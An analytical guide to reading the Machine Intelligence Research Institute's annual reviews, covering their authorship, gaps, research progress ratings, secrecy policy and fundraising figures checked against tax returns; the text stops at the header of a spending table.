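# MIRI's annual reviews: how to read their record of research, money and staff

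## Which reviews exist, who wrote them and what each one covers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than humans. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) says that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000. Under its old name it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and gathered supporters through LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. Singularity University, a separate organization, then bought the Summit, and the institute told donors in its December 2012 fundraising appeal that it had built enough of a movement "to Pivot to Research". From the spring of 2013 it concentrated on technical research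 into how to make very capable AI safe.

MIRI's leaders reviewed each year from 2013 to 2018 in posts on the institute's website, and 2020 in a post that was half review and half plan. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, wrote *2013 in Review* and *2014 in Review* (2015). Malo Bourgon, who became chief operating officer in 2016, wrote *2015 in Review* (2016), *2016 in Review* (2017), *2017 in Review* (2018), *2018 in Review* (2019) and *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).

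| Review | Author | Published | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, in five parts | Muehlhauser | 20 December 2013 to April 2014 | March 2013 to February 2014 |
| 2014 | Muehlhauser | 22 March 2015 | Calendar year |
| 2015 | Bourgon | 29 July 2016 | Calendar year, with some results from early 2016 |
| 2016 | Bourgon | March 2017 | Calendar year |
| 2017 | Bourgon | 28 November 2018 | Calendar year, with remarks on 2018 |
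| 2018 | Bourgon | 31 May 2019 | Calendar year, with hiring forecasts for 2019 |
| 2019 | none | none | none |
| 2020 | Bourgon | 21 December 2020 | The year to mid-December, with plans for 2021 |

### Changes of form, and delays

Muehlhauser first planned six posts on 2013, covering operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, "Friendly AI" research (the institute's term for work on AI with stable, beneficial goals), fundraising, and a strategic plan for mid-2014. He later counted five parts, leaving out the plan. He called the review qualitative, because the institute had no good numerical measures of what it cared about, and personal, because his colleagues saw things differently and he was mostly speaking for himself. In the part on operations, he wrote that he thought he and his fellow executive Louie Helm had spent too much of their own time on office systems, and that the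 institute had therefore made little progress on measuring its work. He also reported that more than 450 volunteers had signed up on a new website and together contributed about 25 hours of labor a month.

A single post replaced the five-part series the next year. In a footnote to the 2014 review, Muehlhauser explained that 2013 had been an unusually complicated year and that the five parts "simply took more effort to produce than it was worth". A new accounting method also let him report by calendar year instead of from March to February. Both reviews therefore cover January and February 2014, so adding their totals together counts those months twice.

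Bourgon kept the single post and most of its order: research first, then recruitment and events, outreach, and fundraising. The reviews of 2017 and 2018 also have a section on spending, which those of 2014 to 2016 lack. He generally left strategy to Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015. The plan for that year is in MIRI's summer fundraiser, which Soares (2015) announced and which set out what MIRI would do at different levels of funding. MIRI published no separate mid-year strategic plan in 2015. The reviews of 2015 and 2016 return to goals from mid-2015 and report how each one stood. On the aim of publishing in more elite venues, for instance, Bourgon claimed "moderate (but not great) progress".

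The reviews of 2014 and 2016 came out about three months after the year ended, the review of 2015 after seven months, and the review of 2017 after almost eleven. Bourgon apologized for the delay of the 2017 review. He had wanted to cite a long update on MIRI's new research and its policy of keeping many results private, and MIRI did not publish the update until late 2018. He promised the next review for the first quarter of 2019, and it appeared two months late.

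These dates affect how much hindsight each review contains. Bourgon described 2017 when most of 2018 had passed, and he edited the research predictions of March 2017 to fit terms that MIRI had since adopted. The post on 2020 came out ten days before the year ended, so its figures are estimates. Bourgon expected spending "slightly above $7.4M", but MIRI later gave $7.7 million as the year's total.

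### The gap at 2019

MIRI appears never to have published a review of 2019. When Bourgon wrote about 2020, he cited no such review. He referred instead to a December 2019 budget forecast of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for the coming year, and to a statement from the same month that the newer research was making "steady progress" but that its concrete results were disappointing. The closest substitute for a review is that December's fundraiser post. MIRI didn't hold another fundraiser for six years.

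Other documents cover parts of the year. The 2018 review, written in late May 2019, includes Bourgon's estimate of how many researchers MIRI would hire by December. The 2019 newsletters list posts, papers and events. The institute's actual income and spending appear only in the tax return and the audited accounts.

### Reports from the Singularity Institute years

The institute also reported on itself before 2013, but more loosely. Its August 2011 strategic plan opens with a letter from Michael Vassar, then president, and a short history with a list of achievements. Most of the plan is about future work. Its three strategies were to solve research problems, attract people and resources, and run the institute better. As part of the third, the institute promised to publish its tax returns, independently audited accounts, and policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and officers' pay.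 The plan also lists two sets of projects, one to be funded by steady donations and one by an extra $500,000.

Fundraising appeals at the end of 2011 and 2012 came with lists of accomplishments. Louie Helm (2011), then director of development, listed a Singularity Summit in New York with more than 900 people, a smaller one in Salt Lake City, two training camps in rationality and a new program for research associates. In the 2012 appeal, the institute counted 11 research publications and a week-long workshop whose participants judged their progress to be worth one to three papers. It also told donors that it had achieved "most of the goals" of the 2011 plan, but did not name the ones it had missed. The lists are useful for dating events but are much weaker evidence of how well the institute was doing, because they include no failures.

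Monthly progress reports cover the time between the appeals. Muehlhauser began them with MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). He opened it by saying that supporters often told him they thought the work important but were "in the dark" about what the staff were doing, and he conceded that the institute had communicated its progress badly. The report covers work ranging from negotiations with conference speakers to bookkeeping, and it records that he and a colleague had started on a formal annual report. The copy on MIRI's website now uses the name the institute took in 2013, alongside the old abbreviation "SI".

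By then Brandon Reinhart had put together a financial history of the institute, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), to decide whether he should donate. He had no affiliation with the institute and had not given to it before. He downloaded its Forms 990 for 2002 to 2009, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and compared each year's closing balance with what the income and expenses implied. Form 990 is the yearly return that tax-exempt organizations in the United States file with the tax authority, and the public can read it. For some years the institute filed the shorter 990-EZ.

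Reinhart found that the returns showed a surplus in every year except 2008 and a heavy dependence on a few donors. He had expected an organization that lost money and lived on many small gifts. In 2007 three donors, Peter Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra, gave $323,000 between them. The institute's assets would not have covered a year of spending. He also found that it had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, for which it was seeking restitution. When readers asked for details in the comments under his post, someone replied that board members could now watch the bank accounts online and went through transactions every month, and that the institute had pressed criminal charges.

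Reinhart's work also showed the limits of tax returns. He could tell by arithmetic that the opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 too low, apparently because the institute had left some program costs out of one part of the form. Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 also looked too high, but Reinhart needed someone inside the institute to account for it. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had counted a month of his 2010 pay in 2009.

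Reinhart favored donating, and he asked the institute to break down its program expenses in more detail and to tell supporters from time to time what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on. The promises in the August 2011 plan and the monthly reports partly met these requests. Muehlhauser did not credit Reinhart with the idea, though he noted in the first monthly report that the staff had sent Reinhart the return for 2010.

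### Which document answers which question

| Question | Where to look | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| What did MIRI do in a year, and did it meet its goals? | Annual review | The author helped run the organization |
| What did it plan to do and expect to spend? | Fundraiser post | MIRI wrote it to attract donations |
| Why did it change direction? | Strategy post | These appear irregularly, sometimes inside a fundraiser |
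| What happened in a particular month? | Progress report or newsletter | Mostly events and publications |
| What did officers earn, and did it lose money or property? | Form 990 | Filing errors occur, and payments can land in the wrong year |
| What are the exact accounts? | Audited financial statements | They begin with 2016 |

These kinds can overlap. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser and strategy update, for example, was both an appeal and a statement of plans. Two documents can also agree because one draws on the other. Bourgon took most of his summaries of important results in the 2018 review from MIRI's 2018 fundraiser post, so the review does not independently confirm the post.

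An outside accountant examines MIRI's accounts, but not its annual reviews. For 2015, MIRI commissioned an accountant's review, which is a lighter check than an audit. In the 2016 annual review, Bourgon explained that MIRI had raised more than $2 million that year, so California law required audited statements from then on. In the 2017 and 2018 annual reviews, he warned that the donation totals might differ slightly from the audited ones.

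### What MIRI has published since 2020

MIRI published no annual review after the post of December 2020. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022 and resumed with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). By then the institute had changed its purpose. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), published that January, Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. He had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive at about the same time. The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated that the new aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

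MIRI's end-of-year update of December 2024 replaced a planned fundraiser, which the institute decided it did not need because it had about $16 million in reserve. The post is short but useful for chronology. MIRI dated the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and the start of its public and policy work to 2023. In one sentence, it also gave the range of its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023, with a low of $5.4 million in 2022. It had published no review for several of those years.

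A year later, MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post was closer to the old reviews. It describes the year's main project, Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the work of the communications and governance teams. It puts 2025 spending at about $7.1 million and the median budget for 2026 at $8 million. It lacks the old reviews' most useful feature, a list of earlier goals with their results. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pressed for evidence of results, an employee, answering in a personal capacity, wrote that smaller and clearer projects had succeeded more often than large or vague ones.

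The 2025 post is also a poor guide to the institute's early history. MIRI wrote there that technical research had been its main focus "from 2000 to ~2022", but in December 2012 it had told donors that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years. The older statement is more trustworthy because it described work MIRI had just finished, and the 2011 plan, which included the Summit, a website and a volunteer program, supports it.

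The newest account of MIRI's finances is its post *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), published on 8 June. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and in total the institute roughly tripled its reserves. The 30 June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), reports media appearances, six workshop papers, translations of the book and a new daily news service, and refers readers to the earlier post for finances. At the start of December 2026, the latest entries on MIRI's blog were mostly policy memos and announcements, and included neither an annual review nor a 2026 fundraiser.

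## How to read the research sections

Muehlhauser measured MIRI's research mainly by counting papers, while Bourgon graded the progress in each research area and compared the grades with earlier predictions. From 2017, MIRI kept a growing share of its work private, so readers had to rely on its leaders' accounts of how that work was going.

### Counting papers

In the 2014 review, MIRI reported 14 technical papers and reports, compared with 10 for 2013. The footnote that lists them is more useful than the totals. Seven of the 10 from 2013 were unusually short reports from a single workshop in December. For 2014, Muehlhauser counted a series of blog posts by Rob Bensinger as one "semi-technical" report. He left out several papers that supported the new research agenda because MIRI didn't announce them on its blog until 2015.

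Muehlhauser's two lists for 2013 also differ. His original review of that year's research lists five papers and seven short reports, 12 in total. The later list leaves out a short philosophical paper that he co-wrote and a paper by Patrick LaVictoire and others on how computer programs can cooperate. The cooperation paper probably moved to 2014, since that year's list includes one on the same subject.

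MIRI published 54 expert interviews in 2014, even though it was winding the project down. Nearly all of them began in 2013 or early 2014, and midway through 2014 MIRI gave interviews a lower priority because each new one seemed to add less.

In the 2015 review, Bourgon separated the year researchers did their work from the year they published it. In the five areas of MIRI's agenda, seven papers that came out in 2015 reported older work, and only two reported research from 2015. Another twelve pieces of 2015 research came out in 2016, were still forthcoming, or had no formal publication. Three of the seven older papers were already among Muehlhauser's 14 for 2014, so anyone who adds up publications across the reviews will count them twice. Bourgon's highlights for 2016 also include two papers at a leading AI conference that he had already listed as research from 2015. A historian should list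 each title with both the year of the research and the year of publication.

### The progress ratings

The areas Bourgon graded come from MIRI's mathematical research program. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, divides that program into the design of highly reliable agents, error tolerance and value specification. MIRI first gave the grades in words and later converted them to numbers: 1 for "limited" progress, 2 for "weak-to-modest", 3 for "modest", 4 for "modest-to-strong" and 5 for "sizable". In the table, the prediction comes before the arrow and the result after it.

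| Area | Main question | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (later "embedded world-models") | How can a reasoner judge unproved mathematical claims, and learn about a world it is part of? | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | How should an agent work out the consequences of its possible choices? | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
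| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | merged |
| Error tolerance | How can people still correct an AI whose design has mistakes? | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | merged |
| Value specification | How can people give an AI the goals they intend? | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | merged |
| Robust delegation | Most of the three areas above, combined | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
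| Subsystem alignment | How can a designer keep parts of a system from working against each other? | new in 2018 | new in 2018 | new in 2018 | 2 → 2 |
| Other | Work outside these areas | new in 2018 | new in 2018 | new in 2018 | 2 → 2 |

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) bases each area's numerical mark on its largest result, so ten modest results earn the same 3 as one. Three "limited" marks do not add up to a "modest" one. Averages across areas or years are therefore meaningless. The marks include results that researchers had not yet written up, but exclude results that MIRI did not expect to publish soon.

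How much trust the predictions deserve depends on when MIRI published them, and only those for 2017 and 2018 are a fair test of foresight. MIRI published its predictions for 2015 together with the results, in July 2016. Soares made the predictions for 2016 privately, early in the year. By the time MIRI (2016) published them in its August strategy update, it was already promising to announce a "sizable new logical uncertainty result". An outsider can't tell how much of that result Soares had seen when he predicted sizable progress on logical uncertainty. He recorded his predictions for 2017 on 21 March of that year, and MIRI published them while most of the year was still ahead.

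Soares and the researcher Scott Garrabrant also graded a program they helped lead, yet the record is unflattering. In the five original areas, 8 of the 15 predictions for 2015 to 2017 were exactly right. In 2018 no area beat its prediction, and three fell short.

### Logical induction

The high marks for 2016 come mostly from one result. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real reasoner may have to guess whether a mathematical claim is true long before anyone proves it. MIRI's researchers wanted a principled way to assign probabilities to such claims.

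In late 2015 MIRI split the problem in two. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. If a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1. Second, probabilities should respect patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof. MIRI found a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible.

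Garrabrant then found a single algorithm that met both, called a logical inductor. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical claims. The prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it showed that such reasoning was possible in principle. It also helped with Vingean reflection, the question of how an agent can trust its own future reasoning. Soares had predicted only limited progress on this question in 2016, and logical induction is the main reason the topic earned a 4.

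### How the 2017 review changed the figures

The 2016 and 2017 reviews both give marks for 2016, but they differ on the prediction for logical uncertainty, which is "sizable" in the 2016 review and 3 in the 2017 review. The result for logical uncertainty is "sizable" in the first and 5 in the second, which are equivalent marks. The marks for decision theory are the same in both.

The 3 is almost certainly a mistake, and 5 is the figure to use. The August 2016 strategy update has "sizable", and the 2017 strategy update has 5. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) also has 5, under the same new area name that the 2017 review uses, so the change of terms cannot explain the difference. The 3 was most likely copied by mistake from the line above, where it is the correct prediction for 2015. The error makes Soares look like a worse forecaster and the year's progress look more surprising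 than it was.

The other difference arose because MIRI regrouped its research areas. In the 2016 review, MIRI reported limited progress in error tolerance and only weak-to-modest progress in value specification, although it had planned to concentrate on both. Bourgon explained that the work was at a very early stage and that, from the middle of the year, researchers had spent less time on research than planned, partly because they were writing up new results and research proposals. In the 2017 review, MIRI replaced these areas and moved most of their problems, along with Vingean reflection, into a new area called "robust delegation". It rated 2016 progress in that area at 4, against a prediction of 3.

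For every year, both the predicted and the actual mark for robust delegation equal the highest of the three marks that went into it, because the largest result sets the mark. This hides prediction errors. In the original areas, three of the five predictions for 2016 were wrong, by three, two and one points. With the new areas and the correct figure for logical uncertainty, only one is wrong, by one point.

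In the 2018 research plans, MIRI itself warned that the new grouping made its 2016 predictions "look more accurate in the above breakdown than they actually were", and it printed a table with the old areas. The 2017 review omits both the warning and the table, and only refers to the research plans in a footnote. There is little reason to suspect MIRI of hiding anything, since it had already published the less flattering version, but a reader who has only the 2017 review will overestimate how accurate the predictions were.

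The marks that disappeared matter because they record the early results of MIRI's second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS). In it, Taylor (2016) posed eight problems about systems like those of the time, such as how a program could notice that its training data left a case undecided. MIRI planned to spend about half its research effort on the agenda, and it classified most of the work as error tolerance or value specification. Neither area got more than a 2 in 2016 or 2017. In the text of the 2017 review, which is still available, MIRI explained that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS because the work seemed "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the researchers on it had moved to other projects. The 4 for robust delegation in 2017 is not evidence of progress on AAMLS.

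One result from the following year shows how the choice of date can affect a mark. Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, found a new way to handle one of the problems that had led to logical induction. Garrabrant thought the result was worth a 2, but he counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat found it, rather than 2018, when a colleague wrote it up. The mark for 2017 was already 2, so it stayed the same, and embedded world-models got a 1 for 2018.

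### How outsiders judged the research

Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding how much to give MIRI, carried out the most thorough outside assessment in 2016. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, but Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor newer staff, so the selection was not simply its best work. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and one program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

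The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. In the 2016 review, Bourgon acknowledged that the assessments were "generally quite critical".

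The reviewers' judgments almost reverse MIRI's own. The paper that most impressed its outside reviewer was about a computer system for checking proofs. It was part of the work on Vingean reflection, which MIRI rated "modest" for 2015. Two of the papers that reviewers found unimpressive came from the work on logical uncertainty, which MIRI had rated "sizable".

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that neither of these two papers was "particularly compelling on its own". He argued that they were valuable for showing that the obvious ways of meeting the two requirements clashed, because trying to combine them had led to logical induction. He also agreed with a reviewer that one of the papers needed natural examples. When the same reviewer objected that the paper's method would take exponential time, he replied that MIRI was not looking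 for practical algorithms. He attributed the wider disagreement to different views on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and on whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Readers can compare his replies with the reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

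MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was right, the reviews are weak evidence against the research, but MIRI's high marks also lack outside support. Muehlhauser had already reported a similar complaint in his review of 2013, writing that the researchers MIRI most wanted to work with often found its papers too informal or too hard to follow.

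Logical induction got no academic review in 2016 because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Two people from Open Philanthropy heard a presentation instead. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) reports that a year later a highly regarded machine-learning researcher gave the result a very positive review, which helped persuade the foundation to increase its support. The foundation was still skeptical of MIRI's research because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments. MIRI's high mark for 2016 therefore has some independent support as a judgment of one technical result, but much less as a judgment of how useful the agenda was for safety.

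### Private research

In 2013 Muehlhauser was already asking readers to accept a judgment they could not check. He thought MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI that year as it had from 2000 to 2012 combined. But he added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had achieved far more in the earlier period than MIRI and its workshops had in 2013.

Private work became central in 2017. MIRI began some exploratory projects that spring and planned to keep them private at least until late in the year, when it would reconsider. It then extended the practice to most of its research. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit. He described the new projects only in general terms.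 Researchers were writing software to test their ideas and hoped to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and control than the usual machine learning methods.

One of his reasons was that research meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful. He thought some discoveries would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in calculations but does not make computers faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which a programmer can largely ignore when building an image classifier, but which was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, so he favored long delays before publication.

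Soares also thought secrecy would speed up the work. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted many of them would benefit from half-formed ideas. The evidence for faster progress was the researchers' own experience, and Soares said he was explaining his thinking, not trying to prove that others should do the same.

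He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback, work less with outside researchers and find it harder to recruit, and donors would have less to judge it by. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed the experiment in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), partly because others could learn from its consequences.

Donors soon had trouble judging MIRI's research. One donor compared AI safety charities' output with their budgets every December, and found MIRI harder to judge in 2017 than the year before. Much of its work was in forum posts, and by published papers alone 2017 looked like a weak year after 2016. The donor still chose MIRI for a significant gift. In 2018 the same donor found that MIRI had published almost nothing, with a few exceptions such as an introduction to its research by Garrabrant and his colleague Abram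 Demski. The donor reasoned that secrecy might be necessary, but that an organization with nothing worth publishing could give the same explanation. Large donors could help by reading the private work and vouching for it. Without such a check, the donor found it hard to give in good faith. Open Philanthropy, however, increased its support in early 2019 and wrote that the basic pros and cons looked much as they had before.

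The policy also changed what the ratings meant. In the 2018 review, MIRI said that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his predictions. His marks covered only published work, and Bourgon warned that they were not "a good proxy" for overall progress, so the low marks for 2018 are not evidence that MIRI's research as a whole had slowed. Bourgon also stopped the predictions, since nobody could foresee what MIRI would choose to publish in 2019.

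He described progress on the private projects as "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", although much slower than MIRI would have liked. He gave no results and had no published predictions to compare this with. By December 2019 MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later MIRI published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

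These statements can all be honest, since a team can meet its early targets and still discover that its approach will not work, or will not work in time. But the 2018 description is evidence of the leaders' confidence and cannot show how much they had achieved. The 2020 admission deserves more trust because it was against MIRI's interest, though it is still an insider's judgment. Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, and he gave no technical details that would let anyone else decide. Soares and some of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the projects.

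## How to read the fundraising and spending figures

Outsiders can check MIRI's finances much better than its research because they can consult its tax returns and audited accounts. The reviews and tax returns agree closely on contributions in most years. The 2013 and 2018 figures need care because MIRI used a different twelve-month period for 2013, and the 2018 review and return differ by roughly $400,000.

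### Contributions by year

MIRI's totals include donations and grants but leave out in-kind gifts, book sales and investment gains. The review of 2013 itemized income from March 2013 to February 2014 without adding it up. Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in XRP, a digital currency, Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000, and about $5,000 came from other sources, mostly a MIRI credit card. These amounts add up to about $1.57 million. The list also has $89,000 of in-kind gifts, which this sum leaves out to match the later reviews.

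The tax figures below come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page where the nonprofit news organization ProPublica collects data from MIRI's Forms 990.

| Period | MIRI's own figure | Form 990 | Gifts that moved the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 to February 2014 | About $1,570,000 | $1,329,419 (calendar 2013) | McCaleb, $525,000 in XRP |
| 2014 | $1,237,557 | $1,237,556 | Thiel Foundation, about $250,000 |
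| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $1,584,114 | An anonymous donor, $219,000 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $2,277,661 | Open Philanthropy, $500,000 |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $5,846,451 | Cryptocurrency, about 42%; Open Philanthropy, $1.25 million |
| 2018 | Just over $5.1 million | $5,518,515 | Open Philanthropy, $1.4 million; an anonymous investor, $1.02 million |
| 2019 | No review | $4,548,281 | No review |
| 2020 | About $6.4 million by 21 December | $7,629,217 | Open Philanthropy, $4.38 million |

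From 2014 to 2017 the two sets of figures never differ by more than $8,000.

The 2020 figure is the sum of three amounts MIRI had received by the time of its post: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI had also just announced a $563,000 award from the same fund, and it didn't make clear whether the $903,000 included it. It probably did, since the EA Forum wiki entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the fund's total support as nearly $900,000 as of July 2022. The figure on the tax return is still about $1.2 million higher than the three amounts combined. Gifts and pledges from the last ten days of December could account for some of the difference, but MIRI did not publish an explanation.

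MIRI's best year for donations was 2021, after the reviews had stopped. It reported contributions of $25.8 million that year, more than in the previous four years combined, and then $1.6 million, $1.2 million and $0.6 million in the next three years. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists donors who gave at least $500,000, but not how much each gave. The first donor listed is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021.

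### Did contributions fall in 2014?

At face value, contributions fell 21%, from about $1,570,000 to $1,237,557. Both periods include January and February 2014, but this matters little because the shared months cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. The difference is therefore between March to December 2013 and the same ten months of 2014.

The change of accounting method makes the comparison slightly less exact. MIRI's winter fundraiser ran through December and January, and Muehlhauser had ended his year in February because some of the money didn't arrive until then. During 2014 MIRI switched to accrual accounting, which records a gift when the donor makes or pledges it, even if the money comes later. A check promised in December 2013 that arrived in February 2014 could therefore count in the older total but not in the 2014 total.

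McCaleb's gifts matter much more. Bourgon later gave the exact sums as $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014. Without them, the older total is about $1,044,000 and the newer one about $1,133,000, a rise of nearly 9% instead of a fall. This fits the 2014 review, in which MIRI reported that fundraising had grown "slightly" apart from McCaleb's gifts.

Even that small rise depends on which unusual gifts a reader excludes. In 2014 MIRI took part in SV Gives, a one-day fundraiser that brought in about $175,000. About $63,000 of this was prizes and matching money from donors who would not normally have supported MIRI. Excluding that $63,000 as well shrinks the rise to about 2.5%.

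Comparing full calendar years from the tax returns gives a very different result. Contributions fell by 7%, but rose by 41% if McCaleb's gifts are excluded. The 41% figure assumes that the 2013 return values his XRP at the same $526,316, which is uncertain. MIRI seems to have kept using the March-to-February total for 2013. In the 2017 review, Bourgon wrote that McCaleb's gift had been 33% of 2013 contributions, which implies a total of about $1.6 million, not $1.33 million. Fundraising from other donors probably did grow in 2014, but the figures are too uncertain to give a precise rate.

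The $525,000 recorded for the XRP gift is its market value on the day of the donation. In a January 2014 appeal, MIRI (2014) told supporters that the XRP was hard to value, and offered to sell them some because MIRI held more than was sensible. By late March it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, so the gift was by then worth much more than the recorded sum.

When MIRI sells donated cryptocurrency, it reports any gain or loss since the donation on a separate line of its tax return. In 2014 MIRI reported a loss of $129,329 on sales of assets, which is why its total revenue for that year is lower than its contributions. Its ordinary investments gained value that year, so the loss probably came from cryptocurrency.

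Comparisons with 2012 are even less reliable. Muehlhauser calculated that funding grew by about 75% in 2013, but he warned that MIRI had become a very different organization. In 2012, some supporters bought tickets to the Singularity Summit instead of donating, and the finances of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, were still mixed with MIRI's. Contributions rose by 32% on the tax returns, but total revenue rose by only 5%.

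MIRI also missed its goal for 2014. Muehlhauser had hoped to raise $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015, and had warned of a substantial chance of failure. He later conceded that the result "fell far short", and explained that MIRI had soon decided to focus on recruiting instead. Yet the same review lists fundraising among the top three goals of the mid-2014 strategic plan, so fundraising was still a high priority.

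### The large gifts from 2015 to 2018

Thiel stopped giving in 2015, after providing about $250,000 in each of the two previous reporting periods. New donors more than made up for the loss, and contributions rose by 28%. The new donors included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded AI safety research, which gave $166,943, and the anonymous donor of $219,000.

Accrual accounting lets MIRI count a donation long before the money arrives, and the anonymous gift may be an example. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page with data from the 2018 tax return, lists exactly $219,000 in pledges and grants that MIRI was still owed at both the start and the end of that year. If this is the same gift, MIRI counted it in 2015 and was still waiting for it three years later. The return does not name the donor, so the matching sums could be a coincidence.

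In 2016 contributions rose by about $701,000. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and Blake Borgeson, a biologist who later joined the board, gave $300,000, together more than the whole increase. Only 45% of the previous year's donors gave again, but MIRI retained 89% of that year's donations by value, which suggests that larger donors were more likely to give again.

Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of contributions in 2017, when prices were very high. Nearly all of it came from four gifts:

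- $1.01 million in Ethereum's currency from an anonymous donor
- $764,970 in the same currency from Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum
- $367,575 in bitcoin from Christian Calderon
- $295,899 in bitcoin from the poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley

Bourgon treated 2017 as an outlier, but pointed out that even without cryptocurrency MIRI had raised about $3.4 million, 1.5 times its entire 2016 total. Much of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $1.25 million, up from $500,000. Excluding its grants from both years leaves about $2.15 million in 2017, 20% more than the $1.79 million in 2016. That is healthy growth, but much less than the 2.5-fold increase in total fundraising.

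Contributions fell by 12% in 2018, and the share from cryptocurrency fell to 23%. The largest individual gift, $1.02 million, came from another anonymous Ethereum investor and probably accounts for most of that share. Holders of cryptocurrency gave only about 6% of the $951,817 raised in the year-end campaign, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million, including $150,000 restricted to a program to retrain people for AI safety work. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million in total.

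### Donor numbers and corrected records

The reviews are less consistent about how many people gave. In the 2016 review, MIRI reported a rise from 491 contributors to 571. A year later, MIRI reported 745 contributors for 2017 and called this 38% more than in 2016, but 745 is 30% more than 571. A 38% rise would mean about 540 contributors in 2016.

The next review has a similar problem. MIRI reported 637 contributors for 2018 and called this a 16% drop, but the drop from its published 2017 count of 745 is 14.5%. A 16% drop would imply a 2017 count of about 758. MIRI had apparently lowered its 2016 figure and raised its 2017 figure without publishing either new number.

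Corrections to the donor database are the most likely explanation. Muehlhauser wrote that staff had spent a lot of time filling gaps in the database just before he published his 2013 figures, and he updated the post after more changes in April 2014. In the 2014 review he said staff still found old errors "every now and then". Bourgon included a similar note in each of the next two reviews. It is safest to quote each count from the review that first gave it and to treat the growth rates as approximate. The 2014 count is also a poor baseline because SV Gives attracted so many small donors.

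### Planned and actual spending

The tax returns supply the spending totals that the reviews of 2014 to 2016 lack. The projections for later years come from MIRI's fundraiser posts and its 2020 update.

| Year | Projected | MIRI's own total | Form 990 |
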